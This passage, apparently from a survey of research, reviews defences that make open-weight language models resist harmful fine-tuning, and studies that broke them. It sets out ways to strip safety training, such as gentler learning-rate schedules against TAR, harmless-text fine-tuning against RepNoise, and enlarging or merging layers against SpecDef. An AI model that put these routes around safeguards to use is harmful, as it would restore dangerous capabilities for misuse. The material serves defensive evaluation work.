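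Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by these two choices. They class twelve as aiming for anchoring and three as aiming for self-destruction. They also reduce the training losses to four templates. In the table, $L_h$ is the model's prediction loss on harmful answers, which the attacker tries to lower. $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, and $L_{\text{align}}$ is $L_c$ plus a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests.

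| Template | Training loss | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Removal of harmful information | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead simulation | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
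| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

To train against a bounded perturbation, the defender looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a limited set $\Delta$ and trains the model to stay aligned under it. Vaccine, for example, trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations. The defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's data or loss, because the training covers every change inside $\Delta$. But a long attack can produce a change outside $\Delta$.

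To remove harmful information, the defender raises the loss on harmful text and adds a penalty, $R_{\text{purge}}$, on useful structure in the activations for that text. RepNoise penalizes that structure by pushing the activations toward random noise.

A look-ahead defence simulates an attack that ends at weights $\theta'$ and applies a penalty $R$ to some property of the resulting model. If $R$ favours refusals at $\theta'$, the method is an anchoring defence, and if it favours uselessness, the method is a self-destruction defence. PATCHER also fits here, although it isn't among the fifteen.

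In coupling, the defender ties progress on harmful data to a loss of general ability, without simulating the attack.

The templates simplify the published methods. For instance, Zloczower and colleagues include a capability loss in every template, but Booster and SEAM have no separate capability term.

### A network that learns to attack

*AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, aims to defend against an attacker who holds the weights and can fine-tune all of them. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduced PATCHER, AntiDote's training procedure alternates between two updates. One trains a hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) to generate harmful LoRA matrices based on the language model's internal activations. The other trains the language model to withstand those matrices.

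Write $P_\psi(\theta)$ for the patch that a hypernetwork with weights $\psi$ generates for a model with weights $\theta$, and $L_s$ for the safety part of the alignment loss. In outline, the contest is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\psi\;L_s\big(\theta+P_\psi(\theta)\big)$$

AntiDote's training is closer to the Stackelberg game than TAR's is. Unlike TAR's simulated attackers, AntiDote's attacker trains against the current model, so it could find damaging changes that ordinary fine-tuning on the defender's data would miss. Once trained, it can also produce a patch without an inner loop of fine-tuning.

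However, the hypernetwork can only generate low-rank patches. A rank-16 patch to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes its effect in at most 16 independent directions, while full-parameter fine-tuning can change it in all 4,096. The PATCHER paper lists AntiDote among the defences designed mainly for attacks like LoRA, although Sanyal and colleagues describe a broader threat.

AntiDote also shows that the templates overlap. Zloczower and colleagues list it under bounded perturbation in their table but discuss it with the look-ahead methods. A generated patch is both a limited change to the weights and a prediction of what an attacker might do.

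### Penalising the first harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalise the progress it makes. With $f$ as the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, their objective is

$$\min_\theta\;f(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_h(\theta)-L_h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

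The bracket is the fall in harmful loss after a step of length $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$ it is about $\alpha\lVert\nabla L_h(\theta)\rVert$, so Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. It doesn't require that loss to be high. In one experiment, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than a model with plain safety training, but its loss fell more slowly and was higher after 2,000 steps.

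With TAR's first-order approximation, the gradient of the bracket becomes the difference between two ordinary gradients, one at $\theta$ and one at the displaced weights. The approximation is much more reliable here than in a 64-step simulation. For small $\alpha$, the difference is close to $\alpha H\hat g$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_h$ and $\hat g$ is the gradient scaled to length 1. That is also the exact gradient of $\alpha\lVert\nabla L_h\rVert$, so the part that Booster ignores is negligible. Each update needs three gradient computations, and safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

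Huang and colleagues designed Booster for fine-tuning services, where customers upload data and the provider does the training. In their default test, the provider fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 customer examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from a sentiment-classification task. A moderation model then flagged 8.3% of the Booster model's responses to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 33.7% for a model with plain safety training. With 2,500 examples, the figures rose to 50.9% and 75.3%.

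The result also depends heavily on the defender's settings. When Huang and colleagues increased the simulated step length from 0.1 to 0.5, the harmful score rose to 72.4%, more than twice the score with no simulated step. The method needs little harmful data, though. With 50 examples the harmful score was 5.1%, but with 20 it was 54.0%.

### Making the attacked model collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, keep the single simulated step but reverse what should follow it. They argue that selective unlearning fails because a model with its general abilities intact can quickly relearn what it lost. CTRAP (short for Collapse Trap) therefore targets those general abilities. Its collapse loss is

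$$L_{\text{col}}(\theta;D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(e\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $e$ is one fixed token, such as "error". The loss is low when the model predicts "error" whatever came before. The defender minimises

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{col}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_h(\theta);\,D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

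where $D_{\text{general}}$ is a set of ordinary conversations. The released model should behave normally, but one harmful step should push it toward repeating "error" even in harmless conversation. A real attack takes many steps, and the loss says nothing about where the later ones lead.

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on Gemma-2-9B with up to 500 harmful examples and no harmless ones. After 20 epochs (1,000 steps) of LoRA fine-tuning on all 500, the CTRAP model's harmful score was 11.3%, compared with 65.5% for a model given plain safety training. The CTRAP model scored 2.5% with 300 examples, so its protection had begun to weaken as the attacker's dataset grew. The harmful examples came from the same collection as those used in CTRAP's training. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, with accuracy on school mathematics averaging 40.7% across three models after either kind of safety training.

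A low harmful score doesn't prove that the model collapsed, since a model that kept refusing would also score low. In a sample answer, the attacked model wrote a few sensible words, then repeated "error" over and over, which looks like collapse. The loss measurements are harder to interpret, because Yi and colleagues treat a rise in collapse loss during harmful fine-tuning as a sign that the trap worked, but by their own definition a rising collapse loss means that "error" is becoming less likely.

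### Setting harmful and ordinary training against each other

SEAM, the method in Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, couples the two kinds of training through their gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. One step of the attack changes the latter to approximately

$$L_c(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx L_c(\theta)-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_c$$

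If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the attacker's step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. For example, suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is $-0.8$, and $\eta=0.1$. One step then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. SEAM includes this cosine in its training loss, so minimising that loss pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions.

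The formula also applies in reverse, so harmless fine-tuning should raise the loss on harmful data and strengthen the safeguard. An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. The SEAM model and an undefended model both refused all unsafe requests at first. After fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless questions, the SEAM model refused 98% of them and the undefended model refused 90%.

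SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises the harmful loss at release, so that the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more. The gradient of the cosine term involves second derivatives, which Wang and colleagues estimate by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights. When they removed the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability.

In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. At the highest learning rate, the SEAM model's average score on four general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%. Wang and colleagues then tried a harder case, in which SEAM's training used seven of the dataset's 14 categories of harm and the attack used only the other seven. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average score for the responses.

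| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended (%) | Harmfulness, SEAM (%) | General ability, SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% and general ability stays above 30%. By that rule, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded, although it left the model much less harmful than the undefended one. At the next learning rate, the model was barely harmful and still capable. SEAM can therefore also work as an anchoring defence, and the model self-destructs only under stronger attacks.

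SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but they may not still do so after a hundred steps of fine-tuning. It also relies on the attacker following the harmful gradient without protecting the model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues only partly address attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving capability, and leave the rest to future work. They tested attacks that mix harmful and harmless examples. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, harmfulness reached 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it.

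In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) attempt a similar coupling using ordinary fine-tuning, with no new loss function. They train the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with a murder might get instructions for making coffee. Training the model toward harmful answers then makes these fluent answers less probable, and Chen and colleagues expect general ability to decline as a result. They prove that this can happen under some conditions in a simplified model of fine-tuning. In a real language model, it depends on how far the damage spreads, because an attacker could teach the model to stop answering questions about murder with coffee instructions without affecting its answers to questions about coffee.

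### Why flattening the loss is not enough

Booster slows harmful fine-tuning by reducing the gradient, but the attacker controls the learning rate. In the one-weight example, each step multiplied the remaining distance to the attacker's target by $1-\eta h$, where $h$ was the curvature. If a defence makes $h$ a hundred times smaller, the attacker can restore the original speed by multiplying the learning rate $\eta$ by a hundred. Training stays stable because gradient descent in this example is stable for any $\eta$ below $2/h$, and that limit has also risen a hundredfold.

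Rosati and colleagues make this argument against simply lowering curvature, though they think a more selective reduction might provide some resistance. The AdamW optimiser makes part of the correction automatically, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size.

The objection is weaker for a fine-tuning service, where the provider chooses the learning rate. Mixed data also helps the defender. If nine tenths of the examples are harmless, their gradients keep their usual size, so raising the learning rate to speed up learning from the harmful examples could disrupt learning from the harmless ones. An attacker who has the weights and trains only on harmful data faces neither obstacle.

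Raising the curvature doesn't slow the attacker by itself either, because with only one weight, the attacker can compensate by lowering the learning rate. The defender needs curvature that differs between weights. Suppose one weight has curvature 100 and another has curvature 0.01. The attacker must keep the learning rate below 0.02 to stop the first weight from diverging. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step moves the second weight only one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance to its minimum, so halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps.

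The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number $\kappa$, here 10,000. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposes making $\kappa$ large for the harmful task. It relies on a standard result for bowl-shaped losses, which for a suitable fixed step size gives

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

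where $\theta^*$ is the attacker's target and $\theta_t$ is the attacker's position after $t$ steps. The experiments used linear and vision models. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a large $\kappa$ permits slow training without ensuring it. In the two-weight example, if the released model differs from the attacker's target only in the steep direction, one step at a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the target.

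### Stretching the weight matrices

SpecDef (spectral deformation), a method from Rosati and colleagues, slows the attacker by raising the curvature of the loss to an extreme degree. Many language models stop learning at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$, so SpecDef tries to make every larger rate unstable. Rosati and colleagues chose curvature over two other ways to slow the attacker. A defender could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise. A defender could also move the released weights farther from the attacker's target, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks.

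This can leave the output unchanged, as in a model with one weight that multiplies its input by 3. The defender replaces that weight with two in a row, 30,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 3. For an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the curvature for the original weight was 1. For the new small weight it is $30{,}000^2$, or 900 million, because any change to that weight is now multiplied by 30,000. Stable training of the small weight requires a learning rate below about two billionths.

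SpecDef does the same to a few matrices in a language model. It multiplies a matrix's largest singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs, and inserts an extra layer that undoes the added stretching. When Rosati and colleagues used a multiplier of 10,000 on five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on biosecurity text broke the model within about ten steps at each of five learning rates. Even a multiplier of a billion changed the model's MMLU score by less than one point before fine-tuning.

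SpecDef blocks legitimate fine-tuning too, which removes much of the benefit of releasing weights. A multiplier that is too small can speed up an attack, because the larger gradients help an adaptive optimiser as long as training stays stable.

SpecDef also assumes that the attacker trains the network in the form the developer released. Someone who recognises the inserted layers could merge them with their neighbours. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can also restore normal training by enlarging the model, and the resources this requires grow only with the logarithm of the multiplier. In a small model with 360 million weights and every layer protected, the attacker had to enlarge the protected network about fourfold for a multiplier of 100,000 and about tenfold for a multiplier of 10 million. They conclude that SpecDef is useful against accidental removal of safeguards and against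 attackers with little money or skill, but can't stop a well-resourced attacker.

### Combining a plateau with uneven curvature

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, BECON, combines flattening with a large condition number $\kappa$. Their analysis of bowl-shaped losses suggests that the attacker progresses slowly when $\kappa$ is large and the harmful gradients along the path are small. The combination also partly addresses the step-size objection, because a few steep directions could stop the attacker from crossing the plateau with bigger steps.

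The plateau term is nearly the same as Booster's penalty, with extra weight on the harmful examples whose loss changes most after the simulated step. For the condition number, BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into $K$ smaller groups and computes the average gradient $g_k$ of each. The squared lengths of these gradients serve as cheap estimates of curvature, and the full loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

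where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The last term rewards a long gradient in one group, while the plateau term tries to make harmful gradients short, so the two partly work against each other. The estimate is also crude, because $K$ gradients reveal the curvature in at most $K$ directions of a space with billions.

Most of the protection comes from the plateau term. In a fine-tuning service test on Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 23.9% after plain safety training. Adding the plateau term alone lowered it to 10.4%, the condition-number terms alone to 20.1%, and both together to 3.7%.

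Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who downloads the model and trains it with LoRA on harmful data alone. The harmful score was 1.0% after 5 epochs, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. With a learning rate five times higher, it was 34.3% after 5 epochs. More steps and bigger steps had similar effects, as expected from the one-weight example. The steep directions didn't prevent the attacker from using a higher learning rate.

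They say BECON still resists many attacks of 75 to 100 epochs, but its scores at those lengths were 50.5% and 52.5%, only 2 to 5 points below those of TAR and RepNoise. The figures better support their more cautious statement that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

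## Why did small changes to the attack break TAR and RepNoise?

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it with a weak attack. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google looked for this problem in TAR and RepNoise, two defences whose developers had released protected models. The group included Peter Henderson, a co-author of *Self-Destructing Models*. They attacked the models by fine-tuning them, which both defences were meant to withstand, and mostly reused the developers' settings with small changes.

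### How RepNoise works

RepNoise (short for representation noising) tries to remove harmful information from a model without simulating an attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train the model to minimise

$$L_c(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{noise}}(\theta)$$

The first term preserves ordinary ability, and the second makes harmful answers less probable. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces this distance layer by layer.

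The noise term is there because a model can make harmful answers improbable by changing only its last few layers. The earlier layers then still contain everything needed to produce those answers, so an attacker has little to repair. If the activations were pure noise, unrelated to the prompt, the later layers would have no information about the prompt and no way to recover it.

Rosati and colleagues attacked a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's responses from 0 to 1.

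| | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| First two terms only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Qi and colleagues summarise this result by saying the model still refused over 90% of the harmful test questions. RepNoise reduced general ability only slightly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 46% to 45%. It also withstood attacks that used categories of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same dataset.

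Rosati and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, and so could harmful questions from a different collection.

### Running the same attack again

In the original RepNoise tests, the attack code went through the examples in a fixed order and the model always chose its most probable next token, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples randomly, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

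They did the same with three of the attacks on TAR's biosecurity version. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and the third restored WMDP accuracy to about 45%. The best result for each attack over five runs was above 60%, compared with about 70% for the undefended model.

The published figures for both defences fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate for single runs. The mistake was assuming that a single run shows what an attack can achieve.

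Suppose an attack restores accuracy to 65% in three runs out of ten and otherwise leaves it at 30%. An attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success ($1-0.7^5$), and can test the resulting models and keep the best one. The average accuracy is only 40.5%, so reporting the average alone would make the defence look better than it is.

Repeating an attack also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that one of their larger TAR attacks takes roughly $9\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, pretraining an 8-billion-weight model on just one trillion tokens takes about $5\times10^{22}$ operations, which is about ten thousand times as many as five attacks. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers report the worst result over several random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), because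 a defender cannot control which seeds an attacker uses.

### The quality of the attack code

The next assumption was that the developers' attack code worked as well as an attacker's would. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's trainer, a widely used tool for fine-tuning language models. Against RepNoise, the attacks became more consistent and made the protected model as harmful as the undefended one. Against TAR, they also generally became more reliable.

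For RepNoise, part of the explanation may be an error in the original attack code. When a program processes several examples at once, it adds filler tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. The original code included the filler and the questions in the loss, so the simulated attack partly trained the model to predict them. Qi and colleagues computed the loss on the answers alone. They also sampled the model's responses with some randomness, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the trainer.

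In the RepNoise tests, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a new test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defence's training data. After attacks with the new data, they found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one.

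### Asking the question differently

One weakness showed up without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test only compares the probabilities a model gives to the four answer letters. On its biosecurity questions, the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored 24.0%, about what guessing would give. Adding the special marker that opens a text raised the score to 39.8%. Qi and colleagues then put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had it write out its answers. It got more than 45% right, whether people or another language model identified the letter it had chosen.

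The low score in the standard format therefore overstated how much knowledge TAR had removed. A model can stop naming the right letter in one format and still be able to give the answer in another.

Tamirisa and colleagues later released a second version without this weakness. It scored between 24.3% and 28.1% across four prompt formats. This version is also the one that often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions, so its low score may partly reflect damage to the model. Except for the prompt experiment, the TAR results in this section come from the second version.

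### Recovering knowledge from harmless text

Both defences were meant to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues tested whether they did, reasoning that if a model has truly lost some knowledge, fine-tuning it on text without that knowledge should not bring it back.

Fine-tuning the TAR model on its retain set alone largely restored its WMDP accuracy in biosecurity. The model might have relearned a little from the general biology in the retain set, but the same kind of training could also restore accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity, which the biosecurity version of TAR had lowered as a side effect. Biology passages teach very little about cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity knowledge must have remained in the weights.

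TAR's training also didn't cover this attack, because none of the simulated attackers for biosecurity used only harmless text. The developers did test an attack that used only harmless economics texts, but at a much lower learning rate.

Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues tried two sets of examples, one that gave the model a more obedient persona and one of ordinary instructions and answers. Their results conflict with those of Rosati and colleagues, who had reported that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this kind. Differences in the prompts or the choice of examples might explain the conflict.

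Rosati and colleagues had also seen a hint of the problem when they fine-tuned RepNoise models on five harmless writing tasks, then attacked each model with harmful data. After one of the tasks, the attack raised harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. They suggested that additional harmless fine-tuning might undo the defence.

The RepNoise paper's main evidence that the method removes information came from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's average activations. The probe was less accurate on the RepNoise model, and attacking that model did not make the probe more accurate. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and recognising a harmful question is different from being able to answer it. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language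 Models* (2026), describes RepNoise's aim as eliminating usable harmful information from the activations. The recovery from 100 harmless examples is good evidence that such information remained in the released model.

### Why a gentler start defeated TAR

The most reliable attack on TAR changed only the learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues took one of the original attacks, which sometimes failed, and gave its learning rate a gentler start and a gradual finish. The new attack consistently restored most of the lost WMDP accuracy with no noticeable extra computation. The original tests had covered several schedules, and the mistake was to assume that these represented the rest.

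The old attacks began with extremely large gradients, which Qi and colleagues suspect broke the model. They found the new schedule by studying these gradients. With its gentler start, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero instead of rising sharply in the first few steps.

In the one-weight example from earlier, each step multiplied the distance to the attacker's target by $1-\eta h$. Suppose the defender has found a place where the curvature $h$ is 1,000, and the attacker uses a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01. The factor is then $-9$, so each step overshoots the target and lands nine times as far away on the other side. After three steps, a starting distance of 0.1 grows to about 73.

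If the attacker starts with a learning rate of 0.0005, the factor is 0.5 and every step halves the distance. If the curvature is lower further along the path, the attacker can then raise the learning rate to its usual value. The defence protects only the region around the released weights, and an attacker can cross that region by starting with a low learning rate.

The real attacks used AdamW, which rescales the gradients and so limits how far a weight moves in one step. But where the loss is steep enough, even a step of normal size can ruin the model. AdamW may also slow the model's recovery, because its running measure of gradient size includes the huge early gradients for some time, which makes later steps smaller.

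TAR's training objective, which rewards high entropy after a simulated attack, helps explain how such a defence could arise. A broken model that spreads its predictions over the whole vocabulary has very high entropy, so the outer loop can succeed by finding weights from which ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model, without removing any knowledge. Qi and colleagues note that the exploding gradients make sense given this objective. The entropy loss held back the simulated attackers at every step, but instability at the start of fine-tuning still seems to account for much of TAR's resistance to real attacks.

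### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers who defended image classifiers had run into a similar problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The adversarial examples may still exist, and an attacker can look for them another way.

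Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations without a proper gradient, some added randomness, and some used computations so long that the gradient exploded or vanished. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around each problem. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the limits each defence's developers had set for an attacker. For the six, accuracy under attack fell to 9% or less.

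Qi and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, cite this history as a warning that defences often fail under slightly different attacks. The comparison with TAR's exploding gradients is an analogy, because someone attacking an image classifier changes the input, while a tampering attacker changes the weights. In both cases, though, a standard search fails because it is blocked near the start, even though the attacker can still reach the goal by another route.

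TAR shows one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, which is that a more restricted attack works better than a less restricted one. An attacker with more freedom should do at least as well, so when this happens, the stronger attack's optimisation is probably getting stuck. Full-parameter fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can make, and many more. Yet LoRA largely broke TAR, while full-parameter fine-tuning with otherwise identical settings restored only about 45% accuracy in the original tests. That was a reason to suspect a problem with the full-parameter attack before crediting the defence.

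The image research also partly supports training against simulated attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly, was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. In one test it kept 47% accuracy under attack. TAR applies the same idea to weights, but its simulated attackers don't try to get around unstable gradients, so its training does not favour a real safeguard over an unstable start.

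### Corrections by TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated these findings and published a revised paper. They traced the prompt weakness to the retain set, which included a large public collection of instructions with a lot of material on the subjects TAR was meant to suppress. As a result, one part of the training preserved knowledge that another part was designed to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained the models with the same method and settings, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that the prompt weakness was gone.

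The second correction concerned the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues had meant to shuffle the data differently in each run, but a Hugging Face component replaced their random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks presented the data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used during TAR's training, which made TAR's resistance look more general than it was.

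After fixing the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same variation Qi and colleagues had reported. Their five repeats of a 1,000-step attack, described earlier, agreed only for the first 500 steps. They report that nearly all the attacks in their test suite gave consistent results up to 500 steps.

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but the revised abstract narrows this main claim to hundreds.

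### What each side established

Qi and colleagues showed that neither released model is secure against an attacker who can choose among ordinary fine-tuning methods. Retraining TAR did not solve this, as their fine-tuning attacks on the retrained model showed. They also gave good evidence that much of the supposedly removed knowledge remained. However, TAR did make some attacks unreliable, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases.

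Tamirisa and colleagues established that TAR's resistance to most of their 500-step attacks doesn't depend on one favorable data order. Qi and colleagues ran all their TAR attacks for 1,000 steps, so their accuracy figures don't directly contradict this claim about shorter attacks. But the claim has known exceptions, including LoRA, and resistance to 500 steps offers limited security because an attacker who can run 500 steps can usually run 1,000.

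## Do later defences hold when the attacker trains longer or searches harder?

An attacker who has the weights can keep training long after a developer's test would have stopped. Zloczower and colleagues measured what happens to newer defences when an ordinary attack continues, using six of the fifteen defences in their survey: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, SAM-unlearning and VAA. SAM-unlearning steers training towards weights around which the loss is flat, to make relearning harder. VAA identifies the safety examples a model tends to forget during harmful fine-tuning and gives them more weight in training.

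They applied each defence to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr) and attacked each result at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every attack used LoRA to fine-tune the model for three epochs (3,375 steps) on the same 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with no harmless data. They also attacked the four undefended models the same way.

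For each run, Zloczower and colleagues saved the model at 21 points and measured its harmfulness and capability. Harmfulness is the average StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, of the model's responses to 1,000 harmful requests that the attacker had not trained on. Capability is average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests.

### What three epochs did to six defences

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372, which is large given that the undefended Llama-3.1 model reached only 0.528 at the highest learning rate. The six defended versions of that model ended between 0.515 and 0.527, so after three epochs the defences made almost no difference. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

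Other runs at the highest learning rate had more varied results.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at end | Capability at release | Capability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model more harmful and more capable, perhaps because further training repaired damage the defence had done. CTRAP is meant to make an attacked model collapse, but here the model lost only seven points of capability and ended up very harmful.

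The attacker got much less against VAA on Qwen3. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while capability dropped to about the level of guessing, which would leave the model of little use to anyone.

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest defensive success, because harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the undefended Zephyr model scored 0.664 on capability, and VAA removed more than half of its capability above guessing before any attack. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to answers that are too poor to be useful. Some of VAA's low harmfulness may therefore come from this lost capability, although an attacker would still have to overcome that loss.

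Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed per run, so they could not measure how much chance affected each result. They trained the defences themselves with adapted code, and chose the settings for four of them partly using the same 600 capability questions. They used SAM-unlearning to protect refusals, although its developers had designed it to remove WMDP knowledge. They did not test TAR or RepNoise.

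The attacker also had only 9,000 examples, and after step 1,125 was repeating them. New examples might have done more damage than repeated ones. PATCHER's protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* offers a possible explanation. Attacks that use small datasets follow similar paths through the space of weights, so a defence trained against a few of them covers most of the others. Attacks that use larger datasets vary more, so they are more likely to take a path that the defence doesn't cover.

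### Searching for the strongest attack

TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, includes nine attacks: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and one method that alters the model's internal activations while it runs. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each fine-tuning attack on each of 21 models. A search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the learning rate, number of steps (up to 1,024), prompt format and other settings for later ones. They kept the most harmful result that stayed within their 10% limit on lost capability.

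Once the search had found good settings, the kind of harmful fine-tuning mattered little. The most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models was training on harmful requests that include a reason to comply. Its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.82 for ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning and the 0.81 for LoRA.

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. TAR resisted best, with a worst score across all attacks that was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful requests in similar ways so that it cannot answer them in detail, lowered the worst score by only 0.01. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model and 9% to 13% for the other four defences.

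TAR started at only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other four scored at least 40%. This complicates the comparison because the 10% limit on lost accuracy is relative to each model's starting score. An attacked TAR model had to keep a score of only about 16%, on a test where guessing among ten options gives 10%. The permitted loss of 1.8 points is also about the size of the sampling error on the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used. An attacker who broke TAR's refusals may therefore have ended up with a much less capable model than one who broke CRL's.

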